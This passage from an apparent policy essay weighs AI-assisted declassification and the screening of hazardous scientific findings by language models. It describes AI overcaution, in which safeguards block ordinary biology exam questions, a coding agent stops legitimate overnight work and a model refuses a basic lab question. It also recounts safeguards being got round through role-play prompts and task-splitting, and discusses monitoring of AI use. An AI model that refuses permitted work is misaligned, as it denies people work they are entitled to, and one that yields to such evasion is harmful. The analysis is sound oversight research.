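
cables released on the software's judgement = 80% × 121,536 ≈ 97,200

missed cables = 0.5% × 97,200 ≈ 486

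exempted cables = 2% × 121,536 ≈ 2,430

share missed = 486 / (486 + 2,430) ≈ 17%

The software would have released about one in six of the cables that deserved exemption, although it agreed with the reviewers on 99.5% of the releases. In screening terms, its hit rate would be about 83%.

The estimate also assumes that the 2,037 cables were typical of everything the software released, that the people who checked them recognised every secret, that all the exempted cables deserved exemption, and that nobody later found and fixed the remaining misses. The figure of 2% is also rounded. Even if the assumptions hold, the estimate depends on only about ten disagreements, and chance alone could put the true share anywhere from about 9% to 27%. Some of the ten may also have been the reviewers' mistakes, which would lower the estimate.

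The department's own target allowed 1% of the software's releases to be wrong. At that rate, the same calculation gives a higher share, about 29%. An error rate of 1% is low for most purposes, but here it is half the size of the group that the review is meant to protect.

Retraining also increased how often reviewers disagreed with the software's releases. In the first round, they disagreed with one or two of the 1,587 releases they checked, or about 0.1%. After retraining, the number of cables the software was confident about rose by half, and the rate of disagreement rose to 0.5%. If the original 60% were as safe as before, the rate among the added releases would be roughly 1.3%, or one in 80. This is a loose estimate because the counts are small, but it makes sense that the cables the software became confident about only after retraining were harder.

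The software still has some use. Before the review, about one cable in 40 deserved exemption, but among those the software released, only about one in 200 did. Under the rule for weighing harms, releasing such a cable is the better choice unless a mistaken release does more than about 200 times as much harm as needless secrecy. The harm is almost certainly below that threshold for a 25-year-old report on a trade negotiation, but very probably above it for a method of making a virus more transmissible.

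### Do people catch the software's mistakes?

The State Department relies on people to correct the software, as do most plans for automated review. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making* (Stites, Howell and Baxley, 2023) describes two experiments that tested how well this works. The researchers were from Sandia National Laboratories, which designs parts of US nuclear weapons. The participants were derivative classifiers, technical experts who compare a document with a written guide to decide whether it contains secrets.

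In the first experiment, 14 of them judged 24 excerpts of about ten lines each, all about one weapon system. Sixteen were classified. Half of the 24 came with a correct suggestion from software, a quarter with a wrong one, and a quarter with none, as a baseline. Participants knew that the final decision was theirs and that it would not affect any real document.

The suggestions came from two kinds of software. A machine-learning tool gave a score, listed the terms it had relied on and highlighted them in the text. A rule-based tool listed the rules in the guide that an excerpt had triggered. When it wrongly labelled an excerpt unclassified, no rule had been triggered, so it gave no explanation.

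Correct suggestions made people better at telling secrets from harmless text, and wrong ones made them worse. People did worst when the machine-learning tool wrongly labelled a classified excerpt "unclassified" and showed its score and highlighted terms. Participants then recognised 25% fewer of the classified excerpts than they did with no suggestion. Sandia kept the actual rates secret, but if people had recognised 80% without help, for example, they would have recognised 60% with the wrong suggestion.

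When the rule-based tool made the same mistake without an explanation, there was no clear drop. Stites and colleagues concluded that people had taken the extra detail as extra evidence. That is plausible and fits earlier work on spam and deceptive writing, but the explanation was not the only difference between the two tools. Each participant also saw only about four classified excerpts with a wrong suggestion, so the 25% comes from a few dozen judgements.

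False alarms did less damage. When the software wrongly marked a harmless excerpt as classified, participants who answered correctly took longer, probably because they read more closely. A review with many false alarms would therefore be slower than its designers might expect, even if people correctly dismissed every one.

The second experiment was more realistic but had only seven participants. Each read between 5 and 14 whole documents, which were 1 to 113 pages long, with an interactive copy of the guide beside the text. Only the rule-based tool made suggestions. When it was right about a classified document, participants were correct twice as often as without help and took 42% less time.

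This time, wrong suggestions did no detectable harm. Participants who received them did 14% better than the baseline, but the margin of error ran from 85% worse to 113% better, so a large effect in either direction is possible. The interactive guide may have helped people spot the errors. It is still worrying that participants who accepted a wrong "unclassified" were more confident than those who correctly rejected it, because a confident reviewer is unlikely to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

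Real classifiers can consult colleagues and reread the guide, and they would learn over time when to trust a tool. The participants had never used this software before, but they were working in a test, where people tend to be careful.

### Missing what is rare

People are worse at finding things they seldom see. Two thirds of the excerpts in the first Sandia experiment were classified, but perhaps only one in 200 of the cables that the State Department's software released should have been withheld.

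People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 by asking volunteers to look for tools among pictures of other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. After a long run of images without a tool, people give up the search sooner.

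Reading a cable is different from scanning a picture, and nobody seems to have measured the effect in disclosure review. But if the people who checked the 2,037 releases also missed 30% of the secrets, those releases would contain about 14 secrets rather than the ten they found, and the share of all exemption-worthy cables that were among them would rise from 17% to about 22%.

Stites and colleagues pointed out that as a tool improves, its errors become rarer, so the people checking it become more likely to miss the ones that remain. A custodian who replaces a mediocre screen with a good one will probably release fewer hazardous findings overall, but can't assume that reviewers will still catch the same share of the screen's mistakes.

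### Tools at other agencies

By June 2024 the software had reviewed 450,000 cables, according to the State Department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024). This is the latest known official count. The department was also improving a model for referrals, testing the method on other kinds of files and designing a dashboard to monitor performance. It promised that people would always judge the uncertain cables and watch for changes in subject matter. The department does not seem to have published audits for any year after 1998, so outsiders can't tell whether the agreement rates have fallen.

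Other agencies have mostly automated the rules instead of building software that learns from past decisions. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar year 2024* (2025) describes several of these projects. An Energy Department tool helps classifiers recognise nuclear secrets. An Air Force project called Battering Ram turns classification guides into a form computers can read, finds contradictions between them and gives evidence for each decision. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, merged 65 guides into one searchable guide. This merger hardly counts as AI, but it removed duplicate and conflicting rules that would have confused a person or a program.

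In 2025 the CIA demonstrated several of its own tools to the Public Interest Declassification Board. The Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS), a University of Maryland centre that works for the government, told the board that it was testing AI models on real records. It hoped to use the best of them for information requests, decisions about what to share with foreign governments, and prepublication review, which has delayed many memoirs. None of these agencies appears to have published error rates for its tools.

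The board has encouraged such trials. At its public meeting in 2024, members and speakers wanted senior officials to pay attention to the projects and agencies to coordinate them. The board has said little about how many mistakes would be acceptable, but an academic panel in April 2024 that included one of its members, Carmen Medina, agreed that the government and the public would have to accept some rate of error. The panellists warned that even a "six sigma" system could make thousands of mistakes a year.

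Six sigma is a manufacturing standard that allows 3.4 defects per million, so a system that met it would have to make at least several hundred million decisions a year to produce thousands of mistakes. Reviewing 650,000 cables a year, such a system would make about two mistakes. The disagreement rate in the State Department's second check on releases was roughly 1,500 times the rate six sigma allows. Present systems are so far from six sigma that the comparison makes them sound better than they are, though the panel was right that some mistakes are unavoidable.

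The panellists also raised the risk that an adversary could hack a declassification system, and one panellist had heard that people were using AI to guess redacted words. If that works, a partial release may reveal more than the reviewer intended, and a decision that was safe in 2010 might not be safe now.

### The Pentagon's pilot

The most ambitious project is the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI tools that the Air Force developed. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered a small trial of it on 5 October 2026, to begin within six months. According to the memo, existing procedures led to wrong classifications that kept useful data from the people who needed it. An Air Force notice in August had cited high error rates, frequent overclassification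 and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages.

If the trial succeeds, ACME will become the Pentagon's single authoritative reference for original classification decisions. An original decision is the first judgement that a new piece of information needs protection, and until now only specially designated officials could make one. This work is closer to hazard review than anything the State Department has tried, because the information is new. But officials still have a legal standard and many earlier decisions to compare it with.

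Josh Wallin, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, told Lawrence that automation could help with mislabelled information, and that most of the material was probably not very sensitive. But software could misclassify documents faster than people do. A faster system would also make it easier for an adversary to piece together a secret from several releases that were each harmless. Wallin also questioned how short the trial seemed. The Pentagon did not immediately say which AI models it would use.

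The Public Interest Declassification Board met at ARLIS on 29 October, joined by White House officials. On 10 November its members discussed what they had learned from a briefing on ACME, according to the board's blog post *PIDB Executive Session Held on November 10, 2026* (brogers, 2026), which includes no verdict on the system. Two weeks later, Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was introducing ACME to manage its growing volume of classified material. No test results for ACME seem to be public, so its accuracy is unknown.

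Government-wide rules barely address accuracy either. Guidance from the secrecy oversight office, ISOO (2026), forbids staff to put classified information into AI systems that connect to the internet, infrastructure outside the agency's control or any other environment not approved for secrets. It also directs agencies to involve their security and technology staff in choosing a system. It sets no maximum error rate for tools that agencies use to decide what to release.

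Interest in such tools extends beyond the United States. In *New report*, Goldenberg-Hart (2026) announced a study of AI for government archives that drew on workshops with the UK Cabinet Office and 27 interviews across the United States and the United Kingdom. Archives in both countries have large backlogs of emails, spreadsheets and other records created on computers.

### The Kennedy files

The best-documented failure of a hurried release since 2024 involved the files on President John F. Kennedy's assassination. On 18 March 2025 President Donald Trump declassified the remaining secret records in the collection, and the National Archives (2025) put more than 80,000 pages online in under 24 hours.

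The pages exposed the Social Security numbers of hundreds of people, many of them still alive. Thieves can use these numbers to open bank accounts and claim benefits in other people's names. One document listed the numbers of more than two dozen people who had applied for security clearances in the 1990s to work on the Kennedy records, according to The Durango Herald. The Archives began screening the files the day after posting them.

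The Archives would normally have caught this. In *Testimony of John Davisson*, Davisson (2025) told Congress that it ordinarily takes care to withhold such numbers when it answers information requests. Davisson's employer, the campaign group Electronic Privacy Information Center, supported opening the Kennedy files but noted that the release had departed from the usual screening (EPIC, 2025). Scholars who spoke to the Associated Press also thought the work looked rushed, and one believed reports that lawyers had stayed up all night working on it (ABC News, *A dump of JFK-related records reveals past CIA secrets*).

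Whether AI contributed to the mistake is unclear. In June 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, said her office had used AI to help decide which of the Kennedy files to release, as Baio reported in *Tulsi Gabbard says she used AI to decide which JFK assassination files*. NewsNation's *Gabbard says AI is speeding up intel work* adds that the tools scanned documents for anything that should remain classified, instead of people reading every page. But Gabbard was also talking about the files on Robert F. Kennedy's assassination, and she did not say which batches the tools had scanned.

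Social Security numbers are private but not classified, so a tool that looked only for classified information could have worked perfectly and still passed all of the numbers. Similarly, a custodian who screens only for dangerous biology could pass a paper that reveals a flaw in hospital software.

The Freedom of the Press Foundation, which campaigns for more openness, drew a different lesson. It asked why nobody had used software to find and black out the Social Security numbers, which is very easy because they follow a fixed pattern. By that reasoning, the release used too little automation. Both points can be true, since a simple pattern search would have taken almost no effort and prevented most of the damage, whatever else people or AI had done.

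No case from 2025 or 2026 has come to light in which AI-assisted review released a real national secret. This is only mildly reassuring, because an agency that discovers such a mistake has good reason not to announce it and send readers looking for the document. Mistakes can also take years to surface, as happened with the nuclear secrets in the open files, and the first cables the State Department released with AI have been public only since autumn 2023.

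### No past decisions to learn from

Charlston called diplomatic cables ideal for a first attempt, because their format changes little from year to year and people had already judged several years of them. A scientific AI's findings, by contrast, may take forms as different as proofs, gene sequences, chemical designs and computer code, and hardly anyone has judged them for hazards.

Software of this kind needs many examples of both decisions, to release and to withhold. If 2% of cables deserve exemption, 100,000 cables provide about 2,000 examples of secrets. The 28 submissions that the Nature journals flagged would be far too few, and editors had flagged them only for possible dual use. Anyone who assembled thousands of truly hazardous findings to train a tool would also create a collection that an attacker would want to steal.

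The scoring method has a more serious weakness when the science is new. A low score means that a cable resembles those that people released in the past. A hazardous finding in an unfamiliar field would resemble neither the released records nor the withheld ones, so it might not score near the middle and be sent to a person. If its vocabulary resembled that of thousands of harmless papers, it could score near 0 and be released without human review. The 1998 cables were no more than three years newer than the ones the software was trained on, yet it could not confidently classify 39% of them until people had judged more of the new batch. Stein told FedScoop that the department has to keep retraining the software as the world changes. The subject matter of scientific findings changes much faster than that of embassy cables, because research aims to discover new things.

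Errors would also be harder to discover in scientific findings. The department's staff could compare the software's decisions with a written policy, so when 170 exemptions looked wrong, someone could check the guidance and settle the matter. Two virologists who disagree about a new mechanism may have no such guidance. If the tool and the experts often disagreed, the tool could be wrong, the experts could be wrong, or the answer might not yet be known.

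Tools that work from written rules, like those at the Energy Department and the Air Force, don't need thousands of past decisions. A custodian could write a guide to known dangers, such as changes that let a pathogen spread more easily, and have software compare each finding with it. That would probably catch many of the obvious cases. To catch a danger that isn't in the guide, the tool would need to use a general description of harm to work out how somebody might misuse a result that no reviewer has seen before.

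## Can language models recognise a hazardous finding?

A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, can follow instructions in ordinary words, so a custodian could describe a hazardous finding in a paragraph and have the model sort thousands of findings by that description. The custodian wouldn't first have to collect thousands of past decisions to train it. How well this works depends on how much the model has to work out for itself.

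Language models are already fast and accurate at spotting a paper's topic, such as recognising that a paper on a faster way to grow a virus in the laboratory is about virology. Applying a written rule is harder. If the rule is to withhold methods that help a pathogen spread between people, the model has to understand what the method does and whether the rule covers it. Models do this fairly well but make many mistakes on borderline cases. The hardest task is to foresee a harmful use that nobody has written down, and there is little evidence that models can do this reliably.

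### Spotting a sensitive topic

In *Automating literature screening and knowledge synthesis with large language models*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) had 11 models read titles and abstracts and decide which papers belonged to a given topic. The topics came from materials science, and the task did not involve looking for hazards. Experts labelled 200 to 440 papers on each of three topics, and the researchers compared the models' choices with those labels.

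At its measured speed, GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the best models, would judge 10,000 records in about three and a half minutes for $41. A person judging two abstracts a minute would need about 83 hours.

The study's main score is balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to relevant and irrelevant papers:

balanced accuracy = (hit rate + 1 − false alarm rate) / 2

Seven of the 11 models scored above 90% on every topic, and the best scored between 96% and 98%. These averages can hide errors that matter for hazard review. On the rarest topic, a material for extracting lithium, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94%. Judging from its other scores, it rejected nearly all the irrelevant papers but missed about one relevant paper in eight. On another topic, the movement of water and ions through tiny pores, it caught about 98% of the relevant papers but wrongly accepted very roughly 2% of the rest. Among 10,000 findings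 with 10 hazards, missing one in eight hazards would let through about one, and wrongly flagging 2% of the harmless findings would produce about 200 false flags.

Recognising a sensitive topic is also not the same as recognising a hazard. A model that flags every virology paper will flag vaccine research too, and a list of sensitive topics can miss a danger in pure mathematics. Topic detection is more useful as a quick first step, which is how OpenAI used it in GPT-5. According to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI's report on the model's abilities and safety tests, a fast classifier first decided whether a conversation was about biology. It caught 96% of the biology conversations, and 74% of the conversations it flagged were about biology. A slower model then applied the rules to the flagged conversations only.

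### Applying a written rule

The slower model compared each conversation with a written list of categories. One category covered help with biological weapons, and another covered any help that would make a real difference to someone designing, modifying or spreading a self-replicating organism. The company allowed general explanations of biology. These rules are close to what a custodian would want from a hazard screen.

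In tests from 2025, the slower model caught 84% of the conversations it should have flagged, and 65% of its flags were correct. OpenAI made the test hard by including cases that an earlier version had missed and cases near the boundary between high and low risk, so the model should do better on ordinary conversations. The company also tuned the model to catch as much as possible, and accepted that it would sometimes block safe uses.

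The model flagged about 46% of the harmless cases if half the test cases were harmful, or about 15% if only a quarter were. Some dangerous content would also get past the first classifier. If the two steps make mistakes independently, together they catch about 80% of the hard cases (0.96 × 0.84). The true figure is probably a little higher, because dangerous biology is easier to recognise as biology than a passing remark about a pet's diet is.

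A newer two-step system refuses a much smaller share of requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a December 2025 trial in which the system ran on real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without affecting users. The first step passed about 5.5% of requests on for closer study, and the system as a whole would have refused 0.05%. Testers also looked for a universal jailbreak, a single trick that defeats the safeguards on many questions. They found none that could extract answers to all eight target questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model's.

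The system refused only 0.05% of all requests, so it can't have wrongly refused much more than 0.05% of the harmless ones. At that rate, 10,000 findings would produce about five false flags, compared with about 500 at a 5% false alarm rate. But most people ask Claude about things like emails and computer code. If 1% of the requests concerned biology (an invented figure) and all the refusals were among them, the system would have refused 5% of the biology requests. A custodian whose AI works on biology should expect a false alarm rate closer to 5%.

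The jailbreak test is also hard to convert into a hit rate. It measured whether determined people could trick the system, whereas findings in a queue aren't written to deceive. A screen can still miss unfamiliar findings, and the test's eight questions can't show how often that would happen.

### When safeguards block ordinary biology

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that sent nearly all biology questions to an older, less capable model. At launch, Anthropic said that its safeguards for all subjects took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average includes sessions from the many people who never ask about biology.

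An anonymous tester tried 120 ordinary exam questions on Fable 5 and reported the results in *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*. The safeguards blocked 43 of them, including 11 of the 15 on virology and all 15 on high-school biology, but none of the 45 on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. The older Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 120. With so few questions, the difference between school biology and virology could be chance. But one of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes, which shows that the safeguards were detecting topics, whatever rule their designers had in mind.

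Anthropic had expected this. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company chose a broad block because misuse could be catastrophic and building a more precise one first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules with advice from experts and retrained the classifier, which cut the biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. The company did not publish how many dangerous requests the new version missed, so outsiders can't tell how much safety, if any, it gave up.

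Biologists have complained about other models too. A researcher wrote in *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) that Claude had refused to explain a basic term in genetics in the same week that it freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. In September, the researcher and a colleague asked six models about a laboratory treatment that removes human DNA from patients' samples to make the microbes in them easier to identify. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The refusal protected nobody, because the other five answered, and the colleague, a molecular biologist, gave the highest marks to two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

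In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a user described leaving the company's coding agent to work overnight before a deadline. The agent stopped with a warning about biological research and an invitation to apply for special access. The user had reported much the same problem a year earlier. Complaints like these don't show how often safeguards block legitimate work, because people rarely post about questions that were answered.

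Companies also differ widely in what they let their models answer. In *Forbidden Science*, Noever and McKee (2025) put several hundred scientific questions, mostly about controlled drugs, to four models. One model refused 73% of them and another refused none. All four models are now old, but a custodian would still have to choose how much to block.

In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi defended the broad safeguards at launch, arguing that users might have preferred to be sent to the weaker model 1% of the time instead of 5%, but the practical alternative was to have only the weaker model. A custodian could make the same argument for a crude screen. If the alternative is to hold all findings until a better screen exists, releasing 95% of them now is better for everyone except the people waiting for the other 5%. Those people would include many of the biologists working on vaccines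 and treatments.

### Does catching more always mean blocking more?

Evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic found that, on cybersecurity tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than the previous version but also refused more harmless ones. Claude Mythos 5.1, by contrast, rarely refused harmless requests about sensitive subjects but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

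A better model can reduce both kinds of error at once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessor and was less likely to refuse harmless ones. The results cover many kinds of harm, so they may not apply to biology in particular. Even so, they suggest that some of today's false alarms come from poor understanding, which better models can fix.

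Other false alarms may remain however good the models get, because the text alone does not show whether research is meant for weapons. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, asked the biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz about the five cases of possible weapons-related research that Anthropic had disrupted. Koblentz said that all five involved pathogens that were already a public health problem somewhere, so studying those pathogens was not suspicious in itself. To judge whether the work belonged to a weapons programme, Koblentz would want to know about the researchers' earlier publications, institution and funding, and any other evidence of such a programme in their country.

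AI companies can collect some of this information about their customers. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a biology model for approved organisations that runs without automatic real-time blocking. Instead, OpenAI checks applicants beforehand and monitors use afterwards, partly because some legitimate research looks alarming out of context. A custodian can't vet the readers of a published finding, so the language model would have to judge how useful the finding is to the most dangerous plausible reader.

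### Foreseeing a misuse nobody has described

In *Malicious Repurposing of Open Science Artefacts by Using Large Language Models*, Hashemi, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested an ability close to foresight. They chose 51 recent papers on language processing that seemed open to misuse, and had three models from 2025 propose a harmful project based on each. One paper described a tool for measuring bias in language models. GPT-4.1 proposed using the tool to find biases that the usual checks would miss, then exploiting them to manipulate public opinion.

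The models produced a proposal for every paper, 153 in all. Each model then rated all the proposals from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, ease of misuse and technical soundness. The table gives the average overall ratings.

| Model giving the rating | GPT-4.1's proposals | Grok-3's proposals | Gemini 2.5 Pro's proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4.39 | 4.39 | 4.48 |
| Grok-3 | 3.96 | 4.09 | 4.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.65 | 3.54 | 3.79 |

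Because of these differences, a custodian who withheld every finding whose proposed misuse scored 4 or more would withhold nearly all of them using GPT-4.1's ratings, and fewer than half using Gemini's. The models' ratings were closest on harmfulness and differed more on whether the misuse was practical. Practicality is often the more important question, since almost anyone could do harm with almost any discovery if they had unlimited skill and money.

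Hashemi and colleagues concluded that the models disagreed strongly and could not yet serve as reliable judges. The averages support only part of this, because they don't show whether the models ranked the proposals differently or ranked them in the same order while some models gave higher scores throughout. A custodian could correct for higher scores by giving each model its own threshold, but this would not help if the rankings differed. It is also unclear which model was closest to the truth, because nobody collected human ratings.

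A more basic problem is that the models found a misuse for every paper. The researchers had picked papers that seemed risky and included no harmless ones for comparison, but a capable model could probably invent misuses for those too. Predicting misuses is only useful for review if the model can also identify which ones would work and give an attacker something new.

The exercise also produced 153 plans for causing harm. The models had refused to write such plans when asked directly, so the researchers used a role-playing story to get around the refusals. A custodian who wanted this kind of review would need a model without the usual refusals, and would have to guard its reports as carefully as the findings.

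A test called TASTE gives indirect evidence on whether models can recognise hazardous findings, since it measures how well they judge research. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose between two proposals for AI safety research in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Guessing would reach 60% on so few pairs about 4% of the time, so even the best model was not clearly better than chance. In November, Sarah Wang reported a rerun with newer models (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance, and two other models scored near chance.

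None of the TASTE questions was about hazards, and a model could be poor at choosing promising projects but good at noticing dangerous ones. Still, both tasks require guessing where research will lead, and companies have few good examples to train models on. They can quickly check whether a model's attempt at a proof succeeded, but it may take years to find out whether a finding will help an attacker.

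Language models' extensive knowledge is the best reason for optimism. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports tests by the biosecurity group SecureBio in which the model scored 41% on difficult virology questions. Human experts scored 23% on questions chosen to suit their specialities. By August 2026, Anthropic had said that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. A model with more knowledge of virology than most virologists should at least recognise a dangerous result that resembles something in the literature.

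A fair test of whether a model can foresee hazards would be hard to design. Researchers could give the model old papers whose dangers people recognised only later, but it would probably have read about those dangers during training. They could use very recent papers, but nobody would know yet which ones were dangerous.

### Findings that are harmless alone and dangerous together

Some findings are hazardous only in combination. Suppose one report shows that a server reveals the names of its private files, and another describes a fault that lets a visitor replace any file whose name they know. The leaked names alone are a minor nuisance, and the fault is hard to use without them, but someone who has read both reports can take over the server. Officials who handle classified information call this data aggregation risk, which Noever and McKee define as separate, innocuous facts that together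 reveal something sensitive.

A review that takes findings one at a time will release both reports. Checking every pair instead would be a huge job:

pairs among 10,000 findings = 10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000

A person spending one minute on each of about 50 million pairs would need more than 400 years of full-time work. At the speed and price that Li and colleagues measured for single abstracts, a language model could check them in 12 days for roughly $205,000, or perhaps twice that because each pair has two abstracts.

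The experts would still have too many false alarms to check. Even if the model wrongly flagged only 0.05% of the pairs, it would produce about 25,000 false alarms, two and a half times the number of findings. Twenty experts who each judged five a week would need nearly five years to check them. Sets of three would be harder still, because there are about 167 billion of them and checking them all would cost nearly $700 million.

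Dangerous combinations can also include work that is already public. Researchers published 3.9 million papers in 2025, so 10,000 new findings would form 39 billion pairs with that year's papers alone. A rival AI company might also release a finding that completes a dangerous combination, and a custodian can't review that finding before it is published.

Each release can also make a later finding hazardous, even if that finding looks harmless by itself. If the custodian has already published the leaked file names, the only way to prevent the combination is to withhold the second report. If the second report had been published first, the custodian would have had to withhold the file names instead. A past decision to release something may therefore turn out to be a mistake even though the reviewer made no error.

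Someone could also create such a combination on purpose. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* points out that a person can divide a large project into dozens of innocent-looking tasks. AI companies try to catch this by looking at a customer's requests over time. According to *Risky Business*, an article from NTI, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, OpenAI found that making a biological weapon would take weeks or months of questions, so its safeguards look for long-term patterns as well as single dangerous requests. Such monitoring could help a custodian notice a suspicious series of questions to a scientific AI, but it can't detect a reader who collects published findings, because that reader doesn't need to make any requests.

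A custodian could avoid checking every pair of findings by listing the steps in each known type of dangerous project. The model would then check whether a new finding supplies a missing step. Checking 10,000 findings against 100 lists means one million checks, which would take less than six hours and cost about $4,100 at the rates above. Because the model would identify combinations by applying written rules, the method works only for projects that somebody has thought of. The lists would also be very useful to an attacker.

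### When the producer reviews its own findings

The simplest arrangement is to have the scientific AI, or another copy of the same model, review the findings. The advantage is that the model that found a difficult result can probably follow it, whereas a weaker model might not understand it well enough to see the danger.

A reviewer that is a copy of the producer has the disadvantage of having learned from the same material. If the producer fails to recognise that a step in a method is dangerous because it lacks the relevant knowledge, the reviewer probably will too. Running the same model again may correct a one-off mistake, but it can't supply the missing knowledge.

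The effect on missed hazards is easy to calculate. Suppose two reviewers each miss a share m of the hazardous findings, and that r measures how closely their misses are related, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Then:

share that both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

If two reviewers each miss 20% of hazardous findings, and their misses are independent, only 4% of those findings will get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 12% will. If they miss the same findings, 20% will, and the second review catches nothing new.

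A second reviewer also adds false alarms if a flag from either one is enough to withhold a finding. Two independent reviewers, each with a 5% false alarm rate, would flag almost 10% of the harmless findings. Li and colleagues suggested taking a majority vote among several models instead, because some models tend to include too much and others too little. With three independent reviewers, each with the same error rates as before, a majority vote would miss about 10% of the hazards and flag only 0.7% of the harmless findings. Both error rates are about half those of a single reviewer or lower, but only if the models make different mistakes.

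Language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but the most accurate models tended to make similar errors even when from different companies. A custodian who buys a second model from a different company will therefore get less protection than the formula gives for unrelated reviewers.

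One case in the study of 51 papers complicates the usual advice to use a different model as the reviewer. One of Gemini's proposals left out the name of the dataset it would need. Gemini flagged the omission when it rated the proposal, and so did Grok-3, but GPT-4.1 marked the dataset as present. Hashemi and colleagues thought that GPT-4.1's high scores partly reflected a bias towards its own work. Its ratings don't support this very well, because it scored every model's proposals highly and gave Gemini's a higher average than its own. Gemini and Grok-3 did rate their own proposals highest, though Grok-3's margin was tiny.

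Human experts have different gaps in their knowledge, because they learn partly from laboratory work and colleagues, and much of what they learn that way is never written down. OpenAI tested this kind of practical knowledge with questions about the steps in creating a biological threat. All the models in the GPT-5 system card scored above 63%, the threshold for the top fifth of individual experts with doctorates, but below the 80% that experts reached by consensus. Newer models may have reached the consensus score. If they haven't, a custodian would gain more from a small panel that discusses the hardest findings than from one expert working alone.

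The panel should reach its own view before it sees the model's answer. In the Sandia experiments, human classifiers recognised fewer secrets when software wrongly labelled a text as unclassified and displayed an explanation, and a language model can write a persuasive explanation for almost any answer.

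## Which designs would reduce the load, and what would each cost?

Better reviewers, human or machine, still judge findings one at a time. A custodian can also change the rules so that fewer findings need individual decisions, or so that a wrong decision doesn't last. Governments, research archives and software companies have tried several such rules, mostly for other purposes.

### Releasing whole subjects by rule

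A custodian could list the dangerous subjects, review the findings on them and release everything else unread, much as the US government once released 40 million old pages in bulk.

US oversight of risky biology relied on a list for years. A 2012 policy covered only experiments that used one of 15 named pathogens and toxins and were likely to have one of seven effects, such as defeating a vaccine. Most biologists could tell at once that it didn't apply to their work. But the list included no coronavirus, and it left out horsepox, a relative of smallpox that a Canadian team rebuilt from purchased DNA. When the team published its work in 2018, critics said the paper could also help somebody rebuild smallpox, which was on the list.

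In July 2026 the US government replaced the list with a policy that covers every biological agent (United States Government, 2026). The test is now whether the work could seriously harm society through one of seven outcomes, such as easier spread or resistance to treatment. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes this as a move from a limited list of pathogens to the potential consequences of research. The policy also bans funding for the creation of mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes made from mirror images of natural molecules. A list of known pathogens would have missed mirror organisms because nobody has made one.

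The general test is harder to apply than a list. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls but thought the policy could turn out anywhere from too permissive to too restrictive. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that several experts thought the executive order behind the policy was so vague that it could curtail low-risk studies with large potential benefits.

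A custodian could instead list the safe subjects and review everything else, so unfamiliar findings would go to a reviewer by default. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, has long exempted some classes of low-risk genetic engineering from its safety rules. NIH's *Request for Comment* (August 2026) proposed extending the rules to all biohazards while removing red tape for low-risk research.

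A list of safe subjects leaves more to review than a list of dangerous ones. If a list of safe subjects released 80% of 10,000 findings unread, and a list of dangerous ones released 95%, reviewers would have 2,000 findings to read instead of 500. A safe list can also be wrong. Listing all of mathematics would have released the lattice attack unread, so the entries need to be narrow, and somebody has to revisit them as the science changes.

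### Reviewing questions before the AI answers

Reviewers who check the questions people put to an AI can cover many findings with one decision. One decision about Anthropic's search for new enzymes, for example, would have covered 3,500 candidates. But OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to get results on 372, so reviewing the problems would have taken more than ten times as many decisions as reviewing the results. Each decision would have been much quicker, since a mathematician can usually state a problem in a few lines, while a proof may fill 62 pages.

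The US government reviews some biology projects in this way before it funds them. In May 2025, an executive order from President Trump stopped federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that make a pathogen more harmful, for example by helping it spread. NIH issued notices that May and June to carry out the order (*USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). The order allowed 120 days for a replacement policy, but officials took more than 14 months.

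The policy bans funding for projects with a substantial risk of a listed outcome that could do serious harm. Projects that might have such an outcome need review:

1. The lead researcher states in writing whether the project could fall under the rules.
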